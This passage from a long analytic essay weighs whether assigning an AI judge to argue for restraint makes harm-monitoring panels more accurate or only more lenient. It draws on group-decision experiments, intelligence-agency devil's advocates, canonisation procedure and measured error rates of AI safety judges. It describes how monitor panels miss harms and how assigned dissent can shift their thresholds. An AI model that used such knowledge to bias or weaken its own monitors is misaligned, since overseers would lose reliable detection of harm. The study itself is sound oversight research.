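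The participants then suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones than any version of the devil's advocate. Whether the advocate believed her case made no difference. This is hard to explain by the statistical argument alone, because a devil's advocate who is known to believe her case provides the same evidence as a dissenter who volunteers it. Nemeth gives a social explanation in an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She compares real disagreement to "a smack on the head" and says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

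But the "authentic" dissenter was pretending too. In the second study, she was the experimenters' accomplice and typed from a script. The experiments therefore varied what listeners believed about the dissenter, not whether she was sincere. If such beliefs also affect AI judges, the effect of a restraint role could depend on whether the deciding judge knows that another judge has been told to argue for restraint.

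If a staged plea for restraint makes the deciding judge think of more reasons to raise an alarm, this bolstering would be a problem for both arguments about the restraint role. The role would not bring out innocent explanations, but it would not suppress true alarms either. The argument that the role makes panels more lenient assumes that a plea moves the judge towards the advocate's side.

### What a confident group chooses to read

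Other experiments measured what groups wanted to read after reaching a preliminary decision. Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, describe the usual procedure. Each group receives one-sentence summaries of expert articles, some for its decision and some against, and chooses which articles to read in full. In one of their own experiments, 44 groups of German naval trainees, each unanimous on whether Germany should have a professional army, chose from five articles on each side. On average, a group asked for 2.3 articles that supported its view and 0.9 that opposed it.

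In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues used this kind of measure to compare sincere and assigned dissent. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others one member had favoured a different option. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the bias towards supporting information more than the devil's advocate did, partly by making groups less confident. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, report that a devil's advocate reduced the bias, though less than real disagreement did. This is a better result for the role than the bolstering that Nemeth found.

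Whether an advocate helps may depend on how confident the group already is. Kerschreiter and colleagues told some groups that they would soon have to refute arguments against their decision, which gave them a practical reason to read the other side. Moderately confident groups then chose articles from both sides or even preferred opposing ones, but highly confident groups kept choosing articles that agreed with them. An advocate might likewise have little effect on a deciding judge that is already nearly certain of harm.

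None of these studies measured whether groups decided correctly. Reading both sides can waste time when the first decision was right. Most judges on a monitoring panel read a fixed conversation and cannot request more material, so this evidence applies mainly to panels with an agent that looks things up, such as the agent in Aetheria that searches for similar past cases.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the behaviour of sticking with a losing course of action or putting even more into it. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two options, then made a series of decisions in groups of three, with or without real disagreement and with or without a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in groups that had both. The result suggests that an assigned advocate may work best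 when someone in the group already has doubts. Less escalation does not always mean more correct decisions, since giving up on a losing investment is sometimes a mistake.

### Choosing a pilot

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, measured whether groups made correct decisions. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student received only six facts about each candidate, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. In this arrangement, which psychologists call a hidden profile, a group could find the right answer only by combining its members' facts.

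The researchers asked each student for a preference before the discussion and used the answers to form groups. They analysed 135 groups, including 19 whose members had all the facts from the start.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
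| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Had all the facts from the start | 19 | 100% |

Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups without it, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. They succeeded more often because they talked more about the best candidate. But when no member favoured that candidate, their 26% success rate was about what they would have achieved by picking one of the four names at random, so disagreement seems mainly to have freed these groups from a misleading consensus. Having one member who favoured the best candidate made a much larger difference.

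All the disagreement in this experiment was sincere, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about assigned advocates. A wrong dissenter also helps only when there are more than two options. An argument between supporters of two poor candidates can draw attention to a better one that nobody had considered. A harm monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, so when the dissenter is wrong, the majority is already right and there is no overlooked third answer to find.

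The experiment also included no groups in which a dissenter challenged a correct majority. It resembles a test of a harm-monitoring panel in which the majority has wrongly flagged every case. Such a test can show how often dissent corrects a group's mistake, but not how often it leads a group to abandon a correct decision.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tested assigned advocacy with 84 students in 28 groups of three. Each group made four choices, such as between apartments or job applicants. In half of the groups, each member had to argue for one of the three options, whatever their own view, and the members swapped options every three minutes. The first three tasks were hidden profiles. In the fourth, the facts each member received already pointed to the right answer, so arguing for another option could only make the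 group's decision worse.

Groups with advocates mentioned 60% of the facts, compared with 53% in the other groups, but advocacy made no significant difference to how often groups found the right answer in either type of task. Across both conditions, groups found it in only 7% of the hidden profiles and in 89% of the fourth tasks. With 14 groups in each condition, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized overall effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or loss.

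The extra facts did not help, perhaps because the groups usually followed their initial majority, as they did in 74 of the 81 hidden-profile discussions that began with one. The number of facts raised that only one member had known did not predict the quality of the decision. The advocates brought out some of what the groups would have missed, as the argument for accuracy requires, but the groups did not change their minds. A restraint role could fail in the same way if the deciding judge reads the innocent explanation and gives it no weight.

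In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but also had more personal conflict. The researchers expect a smaller benefit when the misleading facts are stronger, which may partly explain why Greitemeyer and colleagues found no benefit.

### The case for the devil's advocate

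Most of the evidence in favour of devil's advocates comes from management research. Many experiments in this field gave people a business problem and an expert's recommendation. In the devil's advocacy condition, someone criticised the recommendation. In a related technique called dialectical inquiry, someone also proposed a rival plan. The comparison groups received the expert's advice unchallenged or tried to reach consensus in the ordinary way.

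Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects...*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice alone. People who worked by computer were happier with the process than those who met in person, but equally satisfied with the decision. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups working on a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans.

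Charles Schwenk combined the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis in 1990. Greitemeyer and colleagues found no significant gain from their own devil's advocates, but they cite the meta-analysis for the conclusion that such techniques generally improve group decisions. That view is still common. McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) state it as a premise in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, which presents a questionnaire that measures who takes on the role unprompted.

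Schweiger and Finger (1984), however, called the findings equivocal and questioned how researchers had implemented the two techniques, partly because their own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material mattered. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) followed middle managers over repeated sessions. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite it as evidence that the techniques work better with experience, which an AI judge does not gain if it starts each case afresh.

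Later meta-analyses cover related questions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), who examined team conflict in general, describe evidence that conflict lowers satisfaction and distracts people from their work, but also the argument that teams without conflict may overlook their own inefficiencies. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports on an analysis of 72 studies of information sharing, covering 4,795 groups. Groups did better on problems with a correct answer than on those that called for a consensus of opinion.

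Management researchers mostly compared a devil's advocate with no challenge at all, while Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues compared one with a person who really disagreed. This difference helps reconcile their findings, since an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. For an operator, the practical alternative to a restraint role may therefore be a judge built on a different model, which will sometimes disagree without being told to.

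The management experiments' measure of success is harder to apply to a harm monitor. Having more ideas might improve a recommendation on a business case, but a monitor's verdict is either right or wrong. The advocate's job in those experiments was also different. Criticising an expert's plan is closer to the job of a critic who looks for faults than to that of an advocate who always asks for restraint.

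### From people to language models

Some of the human results depend on conditions that a panel of AI judges usually lacks. In a hidden profile, argument helps because each member knows something the others don't. Judges who all read the same conversation have no private information to share, unless the operator gives them different tools or records. An advocate could still point out an interpretation the others had overlooked.

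The older management experiments are closer to AI panels in this respect. As Greitemeyer and colleagues point out, everyone in them received identical information, and some tested individuals who read a devil's advocate's written case. The devil's advocate may have helped by making each person use the same facts better. A deciding judge that reads an advocate's written plea is in much the same position as those individuals.

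The social risk of dissent should matter less for AI panels than for human groups. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that playing devil's advocate can threaten a person's acceptance by the group. A language model has no social standing to lose, although it may drop an assigned role for other reasons.

Operators can test whether AI judges discount assigned dissent, and can do so more cleanly than Nemeth could. They can give the deciding judge the same argument for restraint twice, once labeled as an assigned role and once as the opinion of a judge that reached it independently. Comparing the deciding judge's hit rates at the same false-alarm rate would show whether the label affects its discrimination or only its leniency.

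Writing a long case against a decision might also substitute for sincere dissent. Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing down why the choice is wrong, and then answer questions about it. She considers this about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get. The firm is a single example without a comparison group. Unlike a restraint role, its method has the people who made the decision write the case against it, which an operator could copy.

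The direction of the dissent carries over less well. A devil's advocate in a human group normally opposes whatever the group favours, but a restraint role opposes only alarms. An advocate in that role may prompt the others to reconsider when the panel leans towards an alarm, but will agree with them when they wrongly lean towards silence. Even if assigned dissent always improved judgment, a restraint role would provide it only where it could lead to fewer alarms.

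Juries are a human parallel to AI monitoring panels because they choose between two verdicts and one side argues for restraint. According to Nemeth, almost 90% of final verdicts match the first-ballot majority. *A Jury of One* says research with mock juries suggests that a minority in favour of acquittal persuades the others more easily than a minority in favour of conviction. This result concerns sincere dissent, since the jurors believe what they argue. The rule that jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt may also partly explain it. Aetheria's deciding judge follows a similar rule when it treats unclear cases as safe, so an advocate for restraint only needs to create doubt.

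## Intelligence agencies and the error dissent was meant to prevent

Every dissenting role is meant to prevent a particular error. A juror who holds out for acquittal guards against convicting an innocent person, and a restraint role guards against false alarms. Intelligence agencies have tried for fifty years to build dissent into their work, but they mostly wanted to prevent the opposite error, so they looked for dissenters who would speak up when everyone else saw nothing to worry about.

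### The war that analysts ruled out

On 4 October 1973, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint report that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely in the immediate future. The agencies knew that Syrian forces were massing near the Golan Heights and that Egypt was holding military exercises. In a bulletin dated 6 October, the day Syria and Egypt attacked, intelligence analysts argued that an attack would be "suicidal" for Syria's president.

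William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence, running the CIA and coordinating the other agencies, for about a month. In a memo that autumn he told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that analysis needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". Both men thought the analysts' problem was poor interpretation more than missing facts. This resembles the first premise of the argument for accuracy, that the panel overlooks explanations, but the analysts had overlooked an alarming explanation rather than an innocent one.

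If a challenger argues that war is coming whenever analysts see no sign of it, an agency that listens to him will issue more warnings, including false ones. He lowers its threshold for warning, while a role that urges restraint raises it. Where war is at stake, Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* recommends accepting more false connections in order to miss fewer real ones. By contrast, researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a connection that isn't there and a much higher chance of overlooking a real one. The post also credits devil's advocacy with reducing both kinds of error. To do that, an agency would have to get better at telling real connections from false ones as well as lower its threshold, and the post gives no error rates to support the claim.

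The war that intelligence agencies missed in October 1973 corresponds to a poisoning that a monitoring panel misses. A devil's advocate who argues for restraint makes such a miss more likely, if the role affects true alarms. An operator who cites 1973 as a reason to have a devil's advocate should therefore appoint one who argues for alarms, unless the panel's judges already raise too many.

Intelligence agencies and operators of AI monitors also find out about different mistakes. When a war breaks out without warning, the miss is public and an inquiry follows. Reviewers of a harm monitor mostly see its false alarms. Colby asked for more dissent in favour of alarm because of a visible miss, whereas MagicSchool made its judges more lenient because of visible false alarms. Operators may like a restraint role because it reduces the mistakes they see, even where misses do more damage.

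### The challenge mechanism, 1973 to 1975

Late in 1973, one of Colby's staff noted that "everyone wants a challenge mechanism" and predicted a quarrel over the details. General Daniel Graham, who ran the staff that coordinated the agencies, tested the idea in January 1974 by having one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. He then suggested using the role for national intelligence estimates, the agencies' joint assessments for policymakers, especially those that had passed unanimously year after year. The advocate's case could go in an annex, labelled as an artificial position. By November the staff had tried an advocate three times, once on a paper about Soviet policy towards the West.

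That month the staff's Product Review Division finished a proposal to make the role permanent. It had interviewed the people who would have to work with an advocate, mainly current and former heads of analytic offices and the national intelligence officers who oversaw the estimates. Most opposed a permanent role. Many thought colleagues and managers should question a judgment while analysts were still drafting it, and some pointed out that urgent papers left no time for a staged debate.

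Another objection was that the role pushes whoever plays it towards "increasingly extreme positions", partly because everyone knows it is an act. A restraint role encourages the same drift. If a user asks about a lethal dose, then about taste, then names a victim, the advocate has to offer stranger and stranger innocent explanations. An alert deciding judge could take a strained defence as a sign that no better one exists, but a judge that responds mainly to fluent argument would miss this.

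The interviewees were also concerned about how policymakers would use the advocate's position. One national intelligence officer asked what they should do with it, other than worry, when the agencies had no grounds for thinking it correct. A deciding judge has a similar difficulty with a plea from a restraint role, because the plea describes how the conversation could be innocent but not how likely that is.

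Richard Shryock, who headed the division, thought these critics had misunderstood the purpose. He thought the challenger should help the analysts notice what they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed, and did not need to present a rival view to policymakers. Because a fresh perspective mattered more than knowledge, the challenger should not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the latest reporting. Many AI advocates would not meet these conditions, because they run on the same model as the other judges and read the same conversation.

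George Carver, who led the national intelligence officers, gave the sharpest reply. "Majorities are sometimes wrong," he wrote in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", but he thought it rash to assume that they always are. Someone who must challenge every judgment puts as much effort into attacking correct ones as mistaken ones, so the value of the challenge depends on how well readers can tell a good objection from a bad one. The argument for accuracy relies on this ability in its third premise, that the deciding judge gives innocent explanations more weight when they are true. Carver did agree that analysts should take particular care with nearly unanimous papers and with those where a mistake could be disastrous.

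In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. The national intelligence officers would make sure that each paper represented minority views. Carver's office would appoint a devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually significant for American interests, its judgments were clearly controversial, or an error would probably have serious consequences. The advocate, a senior officer, would argue the dissenting case from the first draft to the last and seek out other people's dissent. If a mistake could do very serious damage, the advocate and the responsible intelligence officer would report in writing to Colby or the agencies' joint board.

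A harm monitor could follow a similar rule by assigning an advocate to argue against whichever mistake would do more damage in the case at hand. The advocate would argue for raising the alarm when the panel was about to clear a possible poisoner, and for restraint when it was about to send the police to someone's door. This rule would also avoid using an advocate in every trivial case. But the operator would need some way to recognise the serious cases before the panel had judged them.

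The surviving records contain no decision by Colby on Wilson's proposal, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. The division had found in the interviews that managers most readily accepted the versions of the role least likely to have any real effect, which may help explain why the proposal stalled.

### Rival teams and red cells

The next challenge came in 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group outside the agencies that advised the White House, asked for a rival analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Analysts already at work on the official estimate formed Team A. Bush and a committee of the board chose the members of Team B.

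Two of the three exercises, on air defences and missile accuracy, went smoothly and attracted no publicity. In the third, on the Soviet Union's strategic objectives, a Team B led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes wrote a long polemic against the government analysts. Somebody soon leaked it, and opponents of better relations with Moscow used it to support their case. Richards Heuer, a leading writer on analytic methods, later said the episode reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries".

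Team B's members held the hawkish views they argued for, whereas Graham's officer had been playing a part. Their dissent was therefore closer to the sincere dissent that did well in Nemeth's experiments. But people who wanted a harder line had helped to choose them. A monitoring panel could have the same fault if its operator, tired of false alarms, tried several models as the dissenting judge and kept the one that objected to alarms most often. That judge would dissent without being told to, but the operator would have chosen which way it dissented.

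Some intelligence failures were false alarms. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American agencies reported weapons programmes that inspectors never found, so a devil's advocate would have had to argue for restraint. In 2005, the presidential commission that investigated the error recommended groups with a licence "to be troublesome". It added that these groups should not merely take a harder line, as it thought Team B had. Iraq is a better precedent than October 1973 for a restraint role, but it supports challenging whatever the majority believes rather than always opposing alarms.

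Some of the agencies' other arrangements also didn't specify which way dissenters should argue. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, ordered the CIA to create the Red Cell, a small unit that wrote unconventional memos on subjects across the agency's work. The memos were meant to provoke thought, and the CIA did not present them as authoritative. As early as 1986, a senior CIA manager had sent the director a paper arguing that an Iranian victory over Iraq, which most observers feared, might reduce the threat to American interests.

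The closest American parallel to a restraint role comes from law enforcement. In 2023 John Durham, the special counsel who had examined the FBI's investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, recommended that the Justice Department consider appointing an official to challenge politically sensitive surveillance requests. That official would argue against acting on a suspicion about a particular person, as an advocate for a chatbot user does. Like Wilson, Durham wanted the challenger only in a limited set of cases.

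### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel went further than the United States after 1973. Its military intelligence service set up a permanent office to challenge the service's assessments, on the recommendation of the Agranat Commission, which investigated that year's surprise attack. The office is often called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view.

In 2006, during a war with the Lebanese group Hezbollah, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off the coast of Lebanon and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system, because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such weapons. The devil's advocate had argued that reports showed it did. The Leiden post lists this among the cases where the unit made an impact, but since the system was still off, the case is stronger evidence that the advocate was right than that anyone acted on the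 argument.

In September 2023, weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, the head of the unit challenged the belief that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted to keep the peace there. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes four attempts. He sent notes to senior military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September, gave a speech on the 26th, and spoke the next day at a debate before the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

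Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, note that the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, but doubt that more staff would have changed the leaders' minds. People who sincerely disagreed did no better than the assigned dissenter. Analysts had obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault, known as Jericho Wall, and a sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas was rehearsing it. A senior officer replied that it sounded "imaginary". Sentries reported people examining the border fence almost constantly, and a commander threatened one sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking about it.

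The human experiments found sincere dissent more effective than assigned dissent, but here confident leaders dismissed both. This fits better with Kerschreiter and colleagues' finding that highly confident groups kept to articles that supported their views. If the deciding judge has already settled on a verdict, a dissenter cannot improve it.

The wording of the warnings may also have made them easier to dismiss. Hanauer and Connell observe that some sentries and analysts only described what they had seen, others suggested that something might be changing, and a few said outright that an invasion was coming. American agencies attach percentages to their standard terms, so "very likely" means a roughly 80% chance. Without such a scale, a leader could not easily tell a routine observation from a confident forecast.

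The warnings of September 2023 are still weak evidence that the unit could tell real threats from imaginary ones. The officer described them in a letter written two months after the attack, and the thesis he set out there gave no date and did not describe a mass assault across the border. More importantly, an office that exists to oppose reassuring assessments may also have warned in years when nothing happened. A unit that warned of an attack every month for fifty years would miss no attack, even if it could not tell real threats from imaginary ones at all. To measure how well the unit told them apart, someone would have to compare its warnings before attacks with its warnings in quiet periods.

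A 2023 Hebrew history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza measures success differently. According to Kobi Michael's review in *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), from the Israeli security think tank INSS, they hold that the unit succeeds by encouraging "competition over the interpretation", whether or not its own assessments prove right. Competition may well make analysts state their assumptions more carefully. But a challenger could meet this standard while making both false alarms and misses more common, so meeting it would not show whether the challenger makes a harm monitor more accurate or more lenient.

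The paper also finds that the unit was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted its chief. The unit's confrontational methods strained relations with the analysts, who sometimes found that it lacked the details. These findings suggest that the same challenge could carry more or less weight depending on who delivered it, regardless of whether it was correct.

Alexander Claver, who holds a similar post in Dutch military intelligence, is more positive. In *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* he calls the role an enduring means of learning and building trust, though he thinks its future value depends on learning to review complex systems that process large amounts of data. He is judging his own office, and his assessment concerns confidence in the service's work more than the number of errors.

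Some proposed remedies for the failure of October 2023 do not use a special advocate. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* argues for training all analysts to question assumptions, in place of "lone designated contrarians". The Israeli army has said it will base its readiness on what enemies can do instead of what analysts think they intend, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*. Since enemies can do many things they never attempt, this lowers the threshold for preparing. An operator who wants fewer misses, or fewer false alarms, from a harm monitor can also change its threshold directly, without asking an advocate to argue for it.

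### The advocate against sainthood

The original devil's advocate is closer to a restraint role than his successors in intelligence are. He argued against a positive finding, that a candidate deserved to be a saint, and collected every possible objection whether or not he believed the candidate unworthy. The promoter of the cause argued for the candidate.

The Vatican's devil's advocate guarded against the error that was harder to undo, because canonisation is permanent, while the Church could reopen a stalled cause if new evidence appeared. A restraint role, by contrast, guards against false alarms, which are usually easier to correct than misses.

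| Role | The dissenter argues for | Error the role can prevent | Error the role can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger after October 1973 | A warning of war | Missed attack | False warning |
| Vatican's devil's advocate | No canonisation | Undeserving saint | Overlooked saint |
| Restraint role in a harm monitor | No alarm | False alarm | Missed harm |

The Church's reform of 1983 looks like a natural experiment in removing an assigned adversarial role, because canonisations then became much more common. Pope Paul VI canonised 84 people in 15 years, 62 of them in two groups of martyrs. John Paul II, who introduced the reform, canonised 482 people in less than 27 years, nearly all of them after 1983. They included 340 martyrs in three groups, from Korea, Vietnam and China. Without these groups, the average still rose from about one and a half canonisations a year under Paul VI to more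 than five under John Paul II.

But the advocate's departure was only one of several changes. The reform also cut the number of miracles normally required from four to two, gave local bishops more control over the initial inquiry, and replaced the trial-like procedure with a historical study of the candidate's life. The promoter of the faith, as the devil's advocate was formally known, stayed on to chair the theologians who assess each case. John Paul II also wanted more saints from outside Europe. As with MagicSchool's three simultaneous changes, one cannot tell from the totals how much each factor contributed.

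Even a clean experiment would have measured only the number of canonisations. If removing the advocate made them three times as common, the Church might have recognised deserving candidates it used to overlook, or it might have lowered its standards. There is no independent test of sainthood to show which happened. The operator of a harm monitor can have people label a sample of conversations, then count both missed harms and false alarms.

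### What evaluations of the techniques found

American intelligence agencies now teach devil's advocacy as one of many structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for exposing assumptions and considering alternatives. Congress encouraged such methods in a 2004 law after the failures over 11 September and Iraq. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a pilot study for the research organisation RAND, reported that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques worked.

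The researchers read 63 intelligence papers, most of them from the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments. Only 18 showed signs of a structured technique. These papers generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest, most of which assumed that current trends would continue. None of the 18 appears to have used a devil's advocate. Most explored alternative futures, and one set a Team A against a Team B.

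Artner and colleagues did not check whether the papers' judgments proved correct, and they warn against generalising from such a small sample. The comparison also can't show that the techniques caused the broader range. Analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects where several outcomes were already plausible, and a paper built around alternative futures will list more of them almost by definition. A broader range is also less useful to a harm monitor, which has to decide whether to raise an alarm, than to a policymaker, who can prepare for several futures at once.

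The few earlier experiments that Artner and colleagues describe gave mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in a second. In two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, working through scenarios made predictions less accurate. Artner and colleagues also cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held, which is the bolstering that Nemeth observed.

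Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. He surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency and found that a third never used the techniques. He then evaluated 12 of the techniques by sampling from more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: devil's advocacy, brainstorming and the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every plausible explanation and compare each with the evidence. He also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. His experiment with 21 graduate students did not support that conclusion, but it did support two others from the review, about collaboration and the weighing of evidence.

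Later experiments have not given good support to one of the three techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses, even though it was designed specifically to counter bias and became one of the best-known methods in the field. Devil's advocacy and brainstorming have kept their support. That is encouraging for devil's advocacy, but a technique can evidently be rated well in one review of the research and lose that rating within a few years.

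The support for devil's advocacy in intelligence work also comes largely from business experiments by Schwenk and others and from hidden-profile studies such as the one by Waddell and colleagues. This is mostly the same evidence as before, so it should not count twice. Those experiments did not test whether an advocate helped analysts separate real threats from false ones.

A proper test would give analysts past crises, only some of which ended in an attack, and compare their hits and false alarms with and without an advocate. None of the evaluations described here did this. The agencies' experience shows that dissenters have sometimes been right and that leaders have sometimes ignored them, but it doesn't show how much an assigned dissenter affects analysts' ability to tell real threats from false alarms. The evidence is even weaker for a role that argues only against raising an alarm, because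 the agencies' best-known successes are warnings that came true.

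## The starting bias of AI judges and their grip on an assigned role

An advocate assigned to argue for restraint may remove some false alarms if the deciding judge raises many of them. If the judge already lets harmful cases through, the advocate can do little except persuade it to drop the true alarms it still raises. The advocate must also keep to its role, and a model told to argue for restraint may stop when the evidence turns against it or when the other participants disagree. An operator can check the judge's starting bias and the advocate's adherence to its role before running any debate.

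### Two safety judges with opposite errors

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a way to make models that accept speech refuse harmful requests. To count how often the models still complied, they used a judge that other researchers had built by training Mistral-7B, a small model, on human verdicts about refusals. They then had people label 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had written each response. The judge missed 3 of the 186 responses that the annotators called unsafe and flagged 43 of the 314 they called safe.

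In all 43 false alarms, the speech model had refused the request and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger or a legal alternative. The judge apparently reacted to the subject. These cases fit the first premise of the argument for accuracy, that the panel overlooks innocent explanations. An advocate could have pointed to the refusal, and the judge could easily have checked it.

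*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found almost the reverse with a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Two of the researchers labelled 200 responses from text models, 112 as unsafe and 88 as safe. The judge missed 13 of the unsafe responses and flagged one of the safe ones. On this set, a restraint role could have removed at most one false alarm and would have risked losing some of the 99 true ones.

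The formulas for d' and c give the two judges similar discrimination (about 3.2 and 3.5) but opposite thresholds (−0.52 and 0.54). The comparison is rough because the judges read different responses and the second judge's d' depends heavily on a single false alarm.

The second judge may also be more lenient than these figures suggest. To avoid a mostly safe sample, the researchers sampled 100 responses it had labelled safe and 100 it had labelled unsafe. Thirteen of the 100 "safe" responses were harmful. If the judge had labelled nine in ten of all responses safe, with the same share of errors under each label, it would have missed 117 harmful responses for every 99 it caught, and its hit rate would have been about 46% instead of 88%.

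A stronger model can be further from human judgment than a weaker one. On the same 200 responses, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the annotators 82% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 93%. Not all safety judges are as lenient as GPT-4o-mini. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) concluded that a judge was stricter than people after human annotators changed about 11% of its "unsafe" labels to "safe".

The total number of alarms is a poor guide to a judge's bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overestimates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it above that point. Similarly, a harm monitor with a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1% would flag about 2% of conversations if only 1% were harmful. The monitor would seem too suspicious even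 though its threshold was high, and an operator who responded by adding a restraint role would make it even more lenient.

### Judges that approve too much

Judges of other kinds of work are often much more lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The paper calls this tendency agreeableness. High overall accuracy can hide the tendency, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

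If we count a rejection as an alarm, we can put these results on the same scale as those of the safety judges. The third row below uses the limits of 25% and 4% for a typical judge. The fourth row shows Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected the most invalid feedback.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B on harmful responses | 98.4% | 13.7% | 3.24 | −0.52 |
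| GPT-4o-mini on harmful responses | 88.4% | 1.1% | 3.47 | 0.54 |
| Typical judge of programming feedback | 25% | 4% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming feedback | 53.5% | 16.2% | 1.07 | 0.45 |

Gemini caught more than twice as much invalid feedback as a typical judge because it was more inclined to call any feedback invalid. Its ability to tell invalid feedback from valid, measured by d', was practically the same.

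Adding judges did not remove the bias, because the judges shared it. A majority vote of all 14 rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of it and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. Several judges can therefore cancel out one another's biases only if those biases differ.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similarly generous AI judge that rated 54 codebases from 1 to 5. One program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. Its assessment covered the relevant code but treated a fault as a strength, as an advocate might have done.

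An accident showed how generous the judge was. A program meant to improve the judge's instructions replaced them with a placeholder, and the software then recorded a default rating of 3 for every program being judged. These default ratings had an average error of 0.92 points against the reference ratings, compared with 0.96 for the real judge's ratings, which included scattered 4s and 5s.

Wahi writes that his judges consistently found the favourable reading more natural, but his examples support this only for code. His judges of contract reviews were sometimes too strict. One failed an AI reviewer for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though the reviewer had correctly flagged an illegal three-year term. Another failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. Even for code, only 15 of the 54 sets of reference ratings came from people, and a model calibrated to those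 people supplied the rest. All the judges belonged to one model family.

### Why judges err in opposite directions

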